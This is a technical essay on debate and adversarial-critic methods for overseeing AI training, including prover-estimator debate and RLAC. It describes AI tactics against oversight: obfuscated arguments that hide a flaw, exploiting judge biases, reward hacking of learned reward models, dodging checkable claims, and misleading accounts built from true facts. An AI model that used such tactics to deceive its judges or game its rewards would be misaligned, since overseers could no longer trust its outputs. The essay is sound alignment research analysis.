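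The 2026 debates between models leave the question open. DeepMind trained its debaters, but only on short solutions and without recursion, and Carro and colleagues did not train theirs. In a direct test, researchers would train both debaters under recursive rules, on problems where the researchers know which step is wrong. They could then measure how often the critic correctly rejects an answer but disputes the wrong step, and see whether this becomes more common during training.

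*FindTheFlaws* (2025) provides some of the material for such a test because it contains difficult problems with flawed solutions whose errors experts have checked. But somebody had to locate each of these errors, so the datasets may lack the arguments that matter most here, those whose errors are very hard to locate. Researchers could get around this by inserting an error themselves and hiding its location from both debaters.

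### Arguments that can survive a few errors

Obfuscated arguments remain an open problem. In 2025, Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* listed them among the issues that theoretical work on debate still had to address. Later theory specifies more precisely which arguments a guessing critic can test.

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a proposer who claims that most published papers support some conclusion. Suppose there are 99 papers and the proposer says that 66 support it. If there is in fact no majority, at least 17 of those 66 claims must be false, so a critic who checks one at random has about a one in four chance of finding a false claim. If the proposer says that only 50 papers support it, one false claim is enough to remove the majority, so the critic's chance may be as low as 2 percent.

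Li and colleagues' protocol lets the critic win by showing that the proposer's argument depends too heavily on individual subclaims. They consider this reasonable when people have to judge each subclaim, because human judgments are imprecise. The critic's chance of reaching a false claim still shrinks with each level of recursion. If the critic has a one in four chance at each of five levels, it reaches a false claim about once in 1,000 debates. Running 1,000 debates takes much less work than checking all 9.5 billion claims at the bottom of a tree with 99 branches at every split, but it is still a lot for one answer. Li and colleagues prove that no protocol can do substantially better if it can only ask for human judgments and has no information about how they are structured.

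An argument that needs all 100 of its steps to be right is as sensitive as an argument of that length can be, so this protocol would reject it even if it were valid. Barnes and Christiano had already concluded in 2020 that they could trust an argument only if it was small or would take many errors to fail, so that a random search would find a flaw if the argument were wrong. They also believed that many important decisions could not be justified by such arguments.

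## Prover-estimator debate and an attempt to train it

In plain recursive debate, a critic that knows a long argument is wrong still has to guess which step to dispute. Brown-Cohen and colleagues, at Google DeepMind and the UK AI Security Institute, designed a game that removes the need to guess. The critic gives each of the proposer's subclaims a probability of being true, and the proposer must then point to a probability that is wrong. A critic that doesn't know where the flaw is can spread its doubt over all the steps, and it loses only if the proposer knows more about which steps are true.

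The paper calls the proposer the prover and replaces the critic with an estimator. The estimator writes only numbers, so it can't win by denouncing correct answers in harsh language, as the critic in Wells and colleagues' work did. The judge rules on only one small subclaim, at the end.

### How a debate runs

1. The proposer answers a yes-or-no question, and the estimator states the probability that the true answer is yes.
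2. The proposer says whether the estimator's latest probability is too high, too low or about right. It then splits the disputed claim into subclaims.
3. The estimator forecasts which subclaims are true. The forecast covers them jointly, so it can express, for example, that exactly one is false without naming it.
4. A program draws a true or false value for each subclaim from this forecast and works out whether the disputed claim would follow. This checks the new forecast against the estimator's earlier probability.
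5. The proposer picks one subclaim, which becomes the disputed claim of the next round.
6. After d splits, the judge decides whether the last subclaim is true.

A copy of the proposer that is shown none of the debate supplies the evidence for the judge's ruling. This is a form of cross-examination, since the copy can't adjust its evidence to suit the dispute.

Each check pays the proposer

r^k × w × (v − p).

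Here p is the estimator's probability for the disputed claim, and v is 1 if the drawn values make the claim true and 0 otherwise. The proposer's call sets w to 1 for "too low", −1 for "too high" and 0 for "about right". The round number k counts down from d, and r is a fixed number below 1, so the stakes rise with every round. The same formula scores the judge's ruling, with k = 0 and the verdict as v. The proposer can also win a small initial reward of r^(d+1), with the probability that the estimator gave to the proposer's answer. The estimator loses whatever the proposer gains.

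### Why the estimator need not locate the flaw

In an example debate with a single split and r = 1/4, the initial prize is 1/16, the consistency check is worth up to 1/4, and the judge's ruling is worth up to 1. The proposer defends a false claim with a 100-step argument that has one wrong step, and neither player can tell which step it is.

The estimator knows that the claim is false and gives it a probability of zero, so the proposer misses the initial prize. The estimator then forecasts that exactly one step is wrong and that each is equally likely to be the one. This gives every step a probability of 99 percent. The drawn values always include one false step, so the conclusion never follows. That agrees with the earlier zero, and the consistency check pays nothing. The proposer must now bet against one of the 99 percent estimates. If it calls the estimate too low, it gains 0.01 when the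 step is sound and loses 0.99 when the step is wrong, for an average of

0.99 × 0.01 − 0.01 × 0.99 = 0.

Calling it too high only reverses the signs. Under plain recursion, the same argument won 99 percent of debates.

The rules must also reward the truth. Suppose a true claim rests on 100 pieces of evidence, all sound, and follows if more than half of them hold. An estimator that denies the claim must either contradict itself by accepting the evidence or forecast that at least 50 pieces are false. If it makes that forecast, it must give some piece an estimate of 50 percent or less. The proposer then picks that piece and calls the estimate too low.

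| Claim | Estimator's forecast | Initial prize | Consistency check | Judge's ruling | Proposer's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| False, with one hidden flaw in 100 steps | Each step 99% likely | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| True, with 100 pieces of evidence | Honest throughout | 0.0625 | 0 | 0 | 0.0625 |
| True, with 100 pieces of evidence | Denies the claim, accepts the evidence | 0 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 |
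| True, with 100 pieces of evidence | Denies the claim and half the evidence | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

In this invented example, where the payoffs are averages, the estimator loses least by being honest, and the proposer gains more from the true claim than from the false one. The rising stakes matter because, however long the estimator keeps up a lie, the proposer gains more when the lie ends than it lost in total before then.

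### Stability, and a chain that violates it

The true claim in the example had more evidence than it needed. Brown-Cohen and colleagues formalize this as a condition. A split is *ρ-stable* if changing the probability of every subclaim by at most ε changes the probability of the conclusion by at most ρε. (In July 2026 they corrected an error in how their first preprint defined stability.) For the 100 pieces of evidence, ρ is 2, because overturning the conclusion with certainty requires changing the probability of every piece by 50 percentage points.

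A chain of 100 steps that fails if any step fails is far less stable. If the forecast changes from no failures to exactly one failure at a random step, each step's probability of being correct drops from 100 to 99 percent, but the conclusion's probability drops from 100 percent to 0. A change of 0.01 in the steps' probabilities changes the conclusion's probability by 1, so ρ is 100.

An estimator can use this against a valid chain. It gives the true conclusion a probability of zero and each step 99 percent, just as it did for the false chain. These forecasts are consistent, so the consistency check awards nothing. The proposer correctly objects that one step's estimate is too low, but gains only 0.01. An honest estimator would have lost 0.0625, so the estimator does better by denying the truth. The valid chain earns 0.01 and the false one earns 0, the same narrow gap that plain recursion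 left.

A smaller r would restore the estimator's incentive to be honest. With r = 1/100, an honest estimator loses only 1/10,000, but the proposer's guaranteed reward for a true answer also falls to 1/10,000, which is too small to be of much use in training. Splitting the chain into fewer parts each round doesn't help, because ρ^d always equals the number of steps in the chain. If each round halves a chain of 128 steps, ρ is only 2, but there are seven rounds and the initial prize is 1/2⁸, or 1/256.

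### The theorem

Write s for the initial prize, which is 1/ρ^(d+1) when r = 1/ρ, and a for the share of questions that the proposer answers correctly. The main theorem then has two halves:

An honest proposer earns at least s on average, whatever the estimator does.

For any proposer, there is an estimator of limited size that holds its average reward to at most a × s + η.

The first half requires the proposer to know the right answer to the question and to every subclaim it raises, and each split to be ρ-stable. It may fail on a small share of questions where these conditions do not hold. The second half needs neither condition, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe stability as a requirement for usefulness, not safety. Without stability, a proposer with a true answer may go unrewarded, but one with a false answer still can't gain on average.

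The margin η can be as small as desired if the estimator is large enough. A proposer that is right 90 percent of the time earns at most 0.9s + η, so honesty earns a higher reward as long as η is below 0.1s. This assumes a Stackelberg game, in which the proposer chooses a strategy first and the estimator then adapts to it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues would imitate this in training by updating the estimator several times for each update of the proposer.

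The paper describes the estimator's computing needs as comparable to the proposer's, but only in the loose sense of complexity theory. The estimator's size grows with 1/η². With ρ = 4 and five splits, s is 1/4,096, so η has to be below about 1/41,000, which puts 1/η² above about 1.7 billion. The size also grows exponentially with the number of subclaims per split, because the estimator has to represent every combination of true and false. Splitting a claim into 100 parts, as in the example, would be infeasible, and a practical version would have to use a few subclaims per round.

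The proof that such an estimator exists is a thought experiment. It starts with even odds on everything. Whenever the proposer has a test that can tell the estimates from the truth on average, the procedure adjusts the estimates until that test no longer works. A standard result about gradient descent limits how many adjustments it needs. But Brown-Cohen and colleagues stress that the procedure cannot be run, because each adjustment uses the true answers, which nobody has. The theorem shows that a good estimator exists for every proposer, but it does not guarantee that training will find one.

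The guarantee also holds only on average over questions. A false answer can win a particular debate, so the reward is only correlated with the truth. Training can still work with such a reward, but the guarantee is less useful to a developer who wants to judge one important answer.

### What the estimator and the judge have to know

The balance in the hidden-flaw example depends on both players being equally ignorant of which step is wrong. If only the proposer knew, it could pick that step, call the estimator's 99 percent estimate too high, and collect 0.99. It would earn far more than an honest proposer by defending a false claim and then exposing its own mistake. A reader raised this case in the discussion of the post *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025). Irving replied that the players should be the same model or similar ones, and that letting the estimator see the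 proposer's thoughts or context should keep the proposer from hiding anything. He said the guarantee fails if the proposer is a stronger or very different model.

Another reader asked what happens if the judge has a systematic bias, such as finding gloomy claims improbable. The proposer writes the subclaims and chooses which one the judge sees, so it could steer every debate toward a claim that the judge gets wrong. The estimator could try to predict the judge's mistakes, but its forecasts might then contradict one another. Irving agreed that systematic human error is a big issue. The protocol gives the judge an easier question, but the proposer can still hack the judge at the last step of the debate by exploiting any remaining bias.

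Another problem is how to obtain stable arguments. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that they exist whenever each fact has enough independent evidence. The proposer can then present many pieces of evidence for each fact and let the majority decide. However, the protocol can't check whether the evidence is independent. If 60 of 100 studies rely on one faulty dataset, a majority vote looks stable but is wrong, and the honest estimator can't object if the rules already accept the vote as proof. Brown-Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that safety therefore requires independent evidence when developers obtain stability this way. Brown-Cohen and Irving doubt that a judge shown three pieces of evidence could reliably tell whether they were independent.

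### Barnes's assessment

Barnes, who described the obfuscation problem in 2020, praised the technical work in a comment on the post. But she wrote "I don't think this should be a substantial update" on whether obfuscated arguments are a problem for recursive decomposition. She also found the paper's title a bit misleading, and the July 2026 version still has the same title.

Her main reason was that the protocol does not solve her original examples. She had always understood the difficulty as telling a certain class of honest arguments apart from obfuscated ones, since a judge could already avoid being fooled by ignoring every argument that might be obfuscated. She read the 2025 definition of stability as excluding any argument in which errors can accumulate, including a proof that needs all of its steps. The corrected definition allows such arguments but reduces their reward, which is close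 to zero for a chain of 100 steps.

Pfau, another participant, suggested that the paper should change many people's views, because most of those who knew about obfuscation had not realized that it threatened only the ability to reward true answers. He also asked whether Barnes thought the estimator in the proof was too impractical to matter. Pfau and Barnes both seem to be right, but about different things. The proof that a critic can counter an argument with a hidden flaw without finding the flaw is a real advance, since no earlier recursive protocol had that property. But the theorem doesn't enlarge the set of long, fragile arguments that a judge can accept.

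Barnes saw two remaining hopes. One is that obfuscated arguments seldom come up in practice, either because they are hard to build for arbitrary claims or because debaters can usually find a short, stable argument for anything they know. She conceded that the honest debaters in her experiments might have done better by relying on several independent lines of evidence. The other is a protocol that detects when debaters could find a flaw if one existed. Irving agreed and wanted datasets that test for obfuscation, because he thought most experiments since 2020 had been too weak to detect it.

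Pfau proposed one such dataset, in which the debaters see a textbook's proof and argue about whether it uses a particular theorem, while the judge sees only the debate. A dishonest debater could offer a different, valid proof, so the honest one would have to argue about which approach is more natural. Pfau could not say what independent evidence would look like in that argument, which suggests that stable arguments may be scarce in questions of taste and judgment.

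### Checking fewer subclaims

The protocol of Li and colleagues handles the same class of problems without an estimator. The critic either objects that a split is too sensitive or picks a subclaim at random. It needs to understand only how the conclusion depends on the subclaims, not whether any of them is true.

This dependence determines how often the critic should pick each subclaim. The critic gives each subclaim a weight, making the sum of the weights as small as possible while ensuring that any set of errors that would overturn the conclusion has a total weight of at least 1. That smallest sum is the *fractional block sensitivity* of the split, which equals the ρ of the stability condition. Suppose a conclusion needs one key premise and at least two of three supporting reports, and the proposer claims that all four are true. The premise gets a weight of 1 and each report a weight of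 1/2, for a sum of 2.5, so the critic picks the premise 40 percent of the time and each report 20 percent of the time. If the conclusion is false, the critic has at least a 40 percent chance of picking a false subclaim, whether the error is in the premise or in two of the reports.

In general, the critic picks a false subclaim with probability at least 1/ρ in each round, so after d rounds

chance of exposing a false answer ≥ 1/ρ^d.

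With ρ = 4 and five rounds, about 2,360 debates give a 90 percent chance of exposing a false answer. Li and colleagues' lower bound covers protocols that can only ask for human verdicts. It says that a checker that is right with probability 1 − e must ask for at least (1 − 2e)ρ^d verdicts, which is 820 here if the checker is right 90 percent of the time. The bound assumes that every split has a sensitivity of at least ρ and that all the questions at the bottom of the argument are different, since a single answer would settle every occurrence of a repeated question.

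The upper result assumes that both players accept in advance how the subclaims combine, that the proposer knows the answer to each one, and that the judge rules correctly on the last. Occasional mistakes by the judge matter a lot when the critic so rarely reaches a false subclaim. If the judge gets 2 percent of these rulings wrong at random, a true answer loses 2.0 percent of debates and a false one may lose only 2.1 percent. Telling the two apart would take far more than 2,360 debates.

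Li and colleagues' protocol improves on the prover-estimator guarantee in other ways. Its guarantee holds for each question instead of on average, and honesty is each player's best strategy whatever the opponent does. They expect this to make training more stable, but they tested neither protocol. Theirs removes one obvious difficulty, because no model has to learn to produce good probabilities.

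### Guan and Hou's training runs

That difficulty was prominent when Guan and Hou (2026) tried to train the original game. They describe their study, *When Debate Fails*, as the first complete test of prover-estimator debate with language models and reinforcement learning. Most of their runs used Llama-3.2-1B, a very small open model from Meta, in both roles, with separate weights for each. They also tried versions with 3 and 8 billion parameters.

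The questions came from QuALITY, a multiple-choice reading comprehension test whose passages often run to several thousand words. Each debate began with the claim that a particular answer was correct. The proposer split the claim into subclaims, the estimator rated them with access to the passage, and the proposer chose one to split further. In place of a human judge, larger commercial models (GPT-5 mini and Gemini Flash 2.0) judged the final subclaim by majority vote over several checks.

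Guan and Hou trained the estimator with the Brier score, a standard measure of forecasts. If y is 1 for a true subclaim and 0 for a false one, the estimator's reward is

−(y − p)².

Guan and Hou rewarded the proposer for finding subclaims that the estimator had misjudged and for splits that led to correct final answers. They trained it with GRPO, with a penalty for moving away from the original model. Training ran for up to 100 iterations with three debates per question. In line with the theory, they let the estimator adapt first by updating it in every iteration and the proposer in every fifth.

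| What the theory needs | What Guan and Hou measured | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Well-calibrated estimates | Brier score and accuracy | No steady improvement, accuracy around 0.6 |
| A proposer that responds to the reward | Average reward, KL divergence from the original model | Reward mostly negative, KL almost flat |
| Coherent splits | Reading a sample debate | Subclaims drifted away from the main claim |
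| Reliable final rulings | Agreement between repeated checks | Noisy rewards, only weakly related to correctness |

The larger models did no better. Their Brier scores still fluctuated heavily, and the proposer's reward stayed near zero. In a debate Guan and Hou include from the trained 3-billion-parameter model, the first subclaim misrepresented the main claim, and the second was barely related to the first. The estimator gave probabilities near 0.5 at every level.

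The untrained comparison included a few perfect Brier scores of zero, but those came from debates in which the estimator had failed to output a valid probability. Guan and Hou describe two other baselines, a model that answers directly and a conventional debate with a challenger, but they report no results for either. They also don't report how accurately the trained system answered new questions.

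### Obfuscation, exploitation or no learning

In their abstract, Guan and Hou write that the players converged to degenerate strategies that exploited the estimator's weaknesses or settled into uninformative play. Their measurements support only the second description, since estimates near 0.5 are uninformative. If the proposer had learned to exploit the estimator, its reward would have risen and its KL divergence would have grown as its behaviour changed, but neither happened. Guan and Hou themselves conclude that the trained proposer acted much like a fixed policy that occasionally won by chance. The abstract also mentions an analysis of the models' internal representations, but the paper gives no results from it.

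Under the original rules, a proposer that knew whether a subclaim was true could easily exploit an estimator stuck at 0.5. It could correctly say whether the estimate was too high or too low and gain 0.5 from the judge's ruling every time. The proposer didn't learn to do this, which suggests that it couldn't tell true subclaims from false ones, that the noisy rulings hid the reward, or that it had too little training.

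The experiment provides no evidence on whether the protocol prevents obfuscation. In obfuscation, the proposer supports a false answer with coherent subclaims that the estimator rates as plausible and the judge usually confirms, while the one false subclaim remains hidden. The subclaims in Guan and Hou's sample were unrelated to the main claim and so did not fit this pattern. Guan and Hou also had no measure of obfuscation, and they kept their debates shallow to save computing power, which leaves little room for hiding a flaw.

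### Protocol, training method or scale

The failure is only weak evidence against the protocol. The theorem guarantees an honest proposer a reward only if it knows the answers to its own subclaims and splits its claims stably, and these proposers apparently did neither. A reward near zero is roughly what the theory predicts for a proposer that doesn't know the answers. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest using the proposer's average reward to test whether training has worked, and this training failed that test.

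Guan and Hou also changed the game by training the estimator on verdicts about individual subclaims instead of making it lose whatever the proposer gained. Their description of the proposer's reward doesn't include the consistency check between rounds or the rising stakes, both of which the theorem depends on. They also rewarded the proposer for correct final answers, which uses outside information that debate is supposed to do without.

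Guan and Hou attribute the failure to a mismatch between the game's incentives and what gradient-based training can learn. They argue that the failure isn't merely a matter of scale, and they don't think it refutes the protocol. Their explanation could well be right. The theorem guarantees only that a good estimator exists, and the reward for honesty shrinks quickly with the number of rounds, so training could easily fail to find that estimator. But their experiment can't distinguish this explanation from simpler ones, such as too little training. They updated the proposer once every five iterations, so 100 iterations allowed only 20 updates. Even the 8-billion-parameter model, which took four days to train, ran for only 120 iterations. Liu and colleagues trained their policies for up to 1,200 steps before some of the most striking hacks appeared.

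Scale probably mattered as well. Guan and Hou list small models and limited computing power among the likely causes, and the estimator could barely judge statements about a passage it was given. Arnesen and colleagues found that training debaters improved judges' accuracy on reading comprehension questions, so the type of task is not the problem. The flat KL divergence mainly suggests a problem with the training setup. If training doesn't change the proposer's behaviour, the run provides little evidence about what behaviour the game's incentives produce.

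Guan and Hou propose to tackle these problems one at a time. They would first use final subclaims that a program can check, such as whether a quotation appears in the passage. Next, they would collect coherent splits without any training, and then train the estimator alone until its forecasts are good on new subclaims. After that, they would train a proposer against the frozen estimator, then train both players together, and finally test arguments with hidden flaws.

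That last test could use arithmetic problems in which the researchers insert one wrong step and hide its location from both players. An estimator that had learned the intended strategy would give the conclusion a low probability and slightly lower its probability for each step, with the reductions adding up to about one error. An estimator that had learned nothing would answer 0.5 throughout. The same runs would also need to include valid arguments of equal length, because an estimator that spread doubt across their steps too would be exploiting the chain's instability.

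## A critic whose objection is checked by an outside test

Guan and Hou planned to start their repairs by having a program, not a judge, check the final subclaims. In *RLAC* (reinforcement learning with an adversarial critic), Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had already trained models in a simpler game based on the same idea. The critic names one point on which the proposer's output probably fails. An outside tool, the *validator*, tests that point, and the result alone decides both players' rewards.

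### A round of training

One of the paper's examples is an eight-sentence biography of Amina Wadud, an Islamic scholar. In the sixth sentence, the proposer called her the first woman to lead a Friday prayer in a major American mosque. The critic had to give a reason, the number of the sentence with the clearest factual error, and the false claim. Before training, it disputed the opening description of Wadud as a prominent scholar based in the United States. After training, it picked the sixth sentence, because the prayer took place in a church hall in New York.

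The validator first checks that the disputed claim appears in the sentence the critic named. It then checks the claim against Wikipedia using part of FactScore, a fact-checking tool. If the claim is false, the critic receives 1 and the proposer 0. Otherwise the scores are reversed. The critic should win with the mosque claim, although the paper does not give the validator's verdict.

A full round covers 120 people. The proposer writes 10 biographies of each, and the critic makes four objections to every biography, which makes 4,800 checks. Training then raises the probability of biographies that passed and objections that succeeded, and lowers the probability of those that failed. The proposer and critic start as copies of one model but have separate weights.

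Wu and colleagues also trained models to write programs. Here the critic names an input on which it predicts the program will fail, and the validator compares the program's output with that of a reference program. In one task, the proposer's function for resizing a drawing canvas always returned a blank canvas. The untrained critic suggested enlarging a canvas with no pixels, for which a blank result is correct, while the trained critic suggested enlarging one with four filled pixels, which shows that the function erases them.

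### What the check changes

Write R(a, c) for the validator's result, which is 1 if output a passes on point c and 0 if it fails. Training now pushes toward

the answer a that maximizes min over c of R(a, c).

This formula is the same as the one for debate, except that the validator's result replaces the judge's score, so the critic can no longer gain by being persuasive. Harsh language, which helped critics in earlier experiments, doesn't help here because the validator tests only the claim, regardless of the critic's tone or reasons. Invented quotations, which also helped critics before, fail because the validator's first check rejects claims that the proposer never made.

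If the validator is always right, a correct output passes no matter what error the critic names. The acceptance gap then equals the chance that the critic names a real error in a wrong output. A weak critic can make this gap small, but even a dishonest one can't make it negative. The critic can't concede, so it must object even to flawless biographies, but those objections earn it nothing and don't harm the proposer.

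### Results on biographies

Wu and colleagues compared RLAC with two other ways of supplying the reward. FactTune-FS uses FactScore to check every claim in every biography, while ArmoRM is a learned reward model that scores a biography without checking its claims. The table gives averages for eight-sentence biographies that an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model wrote about 50 people who were not in the training set. The FactScore column shows the share of claims that the tool rated correct.

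| Training | Correct claims | False claims | FactScore | Validator calls in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.5 | 12.0 | 0.653 | – |
| Reward model | 23.3 | 8.9 | 0.723 | – |
| Every claim checked | 25.1 | 3.8 | 0.867 | 438,949 |
| RLAC | 24.3 | 3.0 | 0.889 | 76,800 |

RLAC did slightly better than checking every claim, and it used less than a fifth as many validator calls because it checked only four of the roughly 30 claims in each biography. The call counts don't include the computation needed to train and run the critic. In three repeated runs with a 4-billion-parameter model, RLAC averaged 0.831 and full checking averaged 0.793, each with a standard deviation of just under 0.02, so the difference is probably not due to chance.

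Checking fewer claims could work better because, as Wu and colleagues point out, splitting a text into claims can count the same fact many times. In their example, a sentence describing Aaron Kwok as a renowned Hong Kong singer and actor yields six overlapping claims about his profession. Checking all six would give that one statement six times the weight of a claim that appears once.

FactScore supplied both the reward and the final measurement. If it has blind spots, training could exploit them and measured accuracy would still rise, as it did when Liu and colleagues' policies fooled their gold judge. Full checking also has this advantage in the comparison, but the reward model does not.

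### Reward hacking in the baseline

Wu and colleagues interpret the ArmoRM runs as reward hacking, because the policy moved away from its starting point without a matching gain in accuracy. In four-sentence biographies by the 8-billion-parameter model, FactScore fell from 0.696 to 0.654. In the smaller model's four-sentence biographies, the number of claims rose from 16.5 to 23.2 and the number of false claims from 6.4 to 8.7.

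This is weaker evidence than the overoptimization curves of Gao and colleagues. ArmoRM scores several qualities at once, so a policy could earn a higher score by improving on other qualities while its factual accuracy got worse. Wu and colleagues also plot FactScore but not ArmoRM's own score, so their plots don't show whether the reward kept rising as accuracy stalled.

On programming tasks, they compared RLAC with a reward model trained on about 300,000 preference pairs and with rewards from running a fixed set of tests. The scores below are averages over several public benchmarks, for two versions of the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Coder.

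| Starting model | Before training | Reward model | Fixed tests | RLAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 50.8 | 49.1 | 52.3 | 53.2 |
| Instruction-tuned | 55.1 | 55.3 | 55.9 | 56.6 |

RLAC beats fixed tests by less than one point, and Wu and colleagues report repeated runs only for the biographies. But RLAC trained on 2,000 problems instead of about 22,000 and ran 192,000 tests instead of 7.86 million.

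The paper cites a drop in the instruction-tuned model's HumanEval score, from 91.5 to 89.0 percent after training with the reward model, as a sign of reward hacking. But HumanEval has only 164 short problems, so the drop amounts to four problems, and the same model gained 3.2 points on another benchmark. The base model's lower average is better evidence that the reward model misdirected training.

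### Freezing the critic

Wu and colleagues also trained the 4-billion-parameter proposer against a critic that stayed fixed.

| Eight-sentence biographies | Correct claims | False claims | All claims | FactScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 19.6 | 12.1 | 31.7 | 0.619 |
| Frozen critic | 17.8 | 3.8 | 21.5 | 0.825 |
| Trained critic | 21.6 | 4.8 | 26.4 | 0.817 |

The proposer scored slightly higher on FactScore with the frozen critic than with the trained one. But it did so by making about a third fewer claims than before training, and it dropped correct claims as well as false ones. With the trained critic, the number of correct claims rose.

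The proposer soon learned to get past the frozen critic, and about 81 percent of its objections failed. With a trained critic, the failure rate rose more slowly and reached about 60 percent. In programming, the share of the frozen critic's tests that exposed a real error fell from 42.3 to 33.9 percent over three rounds, while the trained critic's share stayed above 39 percent. The final HumanEval scores were 92.1 and 93.3 percent, a difference of only two problems.

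These results favour DeepMind's view that the critic should train alongside the proposer, at least when training lasts long enough for the proposer to adapt. A frozen critic can still help, since it removed most of the false claims. A fall in the critic's success rate is an imperfect sign of exploitation, because it can also mean that the proposer is making fewer errors.

### Avoiding checkable claims

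A proposer can win this game by saying little that could be false, because the biography reward gives no credit for being informative. Suppose each claim in a biography has an independent 90 percent chance of being true, and the critic always finds a false claim if there is one. The proposer then wins 59 percent of the time with five claims, but only 4 percent of the time with 30.

This tactic is harder to use with programs because the critic chooses the input that the program must handle, whereas in a biography the critic can dispute only what the proposer chose to write.

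The run with the frozen critic is the clearest sign in RLAC that a proposer responded to this incentive. With a trained critic, the larger model's total claims also fell, from 34.5 to 27.4, but its correct claims rose, so the drop came entirely from false claims. In a similar test on medical conditions, total claims fell only from 37.4 to 36.9, and correct claims rose from 34.0 to 35.2. These results give no evidence that the proposer learned to avoid checkable statements when the critic trained with it.

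But the experiment could have missed a subtler form of avoidance, because Wu and colleagues did not measure whether the remaining claims became vaguer or more obvious. "She wrote several books" counts as one correct claim, and a statement giving a book's title and year of publication might also count as one. The instruction to write a set number of sentences also limited how much the proposer could leave out.

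Policies learn subtler evasions when the reward depends only on accuracy. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model without a critic, rewarding it for the share of its claims that web searches supported. That share rose from 45.0 to 69.7 percent, and the number of supported claims per answer rose from 23.5 to 30.0. Yet a GPT-4o judge preferred the trained model's answers to the original model's only 43.5 percent of the time. Adding a reward for detail lowered this to 36.9 percent, because the model padded its answers with true but less relevant facts. When asked who Leon Wildes was, a model in an early experiment called him an immigration attorney, said that details of his work were not readily available, and then listed facts about immigration law.

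Chen and colleagues largely fixed this by adding a reward for answers that a language model preferred to the original model's. The trained model then won 54.4 percent of comparisons, and 68.1 percent of its claims were supported. But this puts a judge back into the reward, and the policy might learn to exploit that judge. Rewarding coverage alone causes the opposite problem. *Eat Your Precision* (2026) found that policies also hack rewards for covering checklist items, and added a second reward that requires each part of an answer to be both necessary and correct.

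### What the validator and the critic have to get right

The outside test prevents the critic from winning by persuasion, but both players can still exploit the validator's errors. The proposer gains when the validator accepts a false claim, and the critic gains when it rejects a true one. Suppose the validator wrongly rejects a random 5 percent of true claims. About 72 percent of perfectly accurate biographies with 25 claims would then contain at least one claim that the validator rejects, and a critic that learned to recognize those claims would defeat all of these biographies. FactScore could wrongly reject a true claim that is missing from Wikipedia.

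Wu and colleagues tested how much the validator matters by replacing its verdicts with random ones. FactScore ended at 0.607, close to the untrained model's 0.619. This was predictable because random verdicts contain no information about the biographies. A more useful test would use a validator that is usually right but consistently makes the same kinds of mistakes.

The canvas example shows how a validator could misjudge a program. The task was to fill "the new area" with empty pixels, and the critic assumed the old pixels should stay. If the reference program had also erased them, the validator would have rejected the objection. The dataset had no reference programs, so Wu and colleagues had Qwen2.5-Coder write them and kept those that passed the dataset's own tests. Using GPT-4o's programs instead gave almost the same average score, 56.5 against 56.6, so errors the reference programs share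 with the proposer probably don't explain the gains.

Even a perfect validator could catch only the errors that the critic names. Late in training, about 60 percent of the critic's objections failed, even though the trained models' biographies still contained three to five false claims on average. A critic that could only guess where a long argument fails would do no better with a validator than in plain recursive debate.

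RLAC also needs a source of truth for each disputed point, such as Wikipedia or a reference program. This is easier to meet than a requirement to check whole outputs, so the method could be useful for long reports that make many small checkable claims. It helps less with questions where nobody can settle even the small claims.

### True claims in a false account

An output can also mislead when every claim in it passes a fact check. Chiang and Lee (2024), in *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies*, had an older Llama model write a biography of Dick Hanley, a name shared by a swimmer and an American football figure. The model gave the swimmer's birth date and the football figure's date of death as if they belonged to one man. Wikipedia supports each claim, so the biography earned a FactScore of 100 percent. When human annotators required all the claims that seemed to describe one person to fit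 the same real person, the scores of the models that mixed people up fell by 8 to 16 percent.

Zheng, Lapata and Pan (2025), in *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts*, built misleading stories by changing the order of true events. In one, a woman's outing with another man appears to provoke her partner's violence, when the violence came first. They measured how well different tools could tell such stories from accurate ones, on a scale where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect. FactScore got 50.45. GPT-4o mini, a small 2024 model, did better when it assessed the whole text at once, but reached only 64.23. A method that also checked the order of events outperformed existing claim-by-claim methods.

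The biography critic in RLAC could not object to a misleading implication of the whole text, even if it noticed one. It has to identify a false claim in a single sentence, and the validator rejects any claim that the sentence doesn't contain. A developer could let the critic dispute what the whole text implies, but the validator would then have to decide what a reader would conclude. That task is much closer to a judge's, so the critic could again win by persuasion.

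Omissions are harder still to challenge. *The Deliberative Illusion* (2026) notes that leaving out caveats or counterevidence can make the remaining true facts misleading. *SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods for fact-checking, found no criterion in the work it covered to guarantee that splitting a claim into small facts preserves its truth. The survey gives a more optimistic assessment of checking arithmetic claims. The VeriFin system compares financial claims with filed data and checks them with a logic solver. It accepted none of 600 incorrect claims, while other methods accepted 6 to 92.
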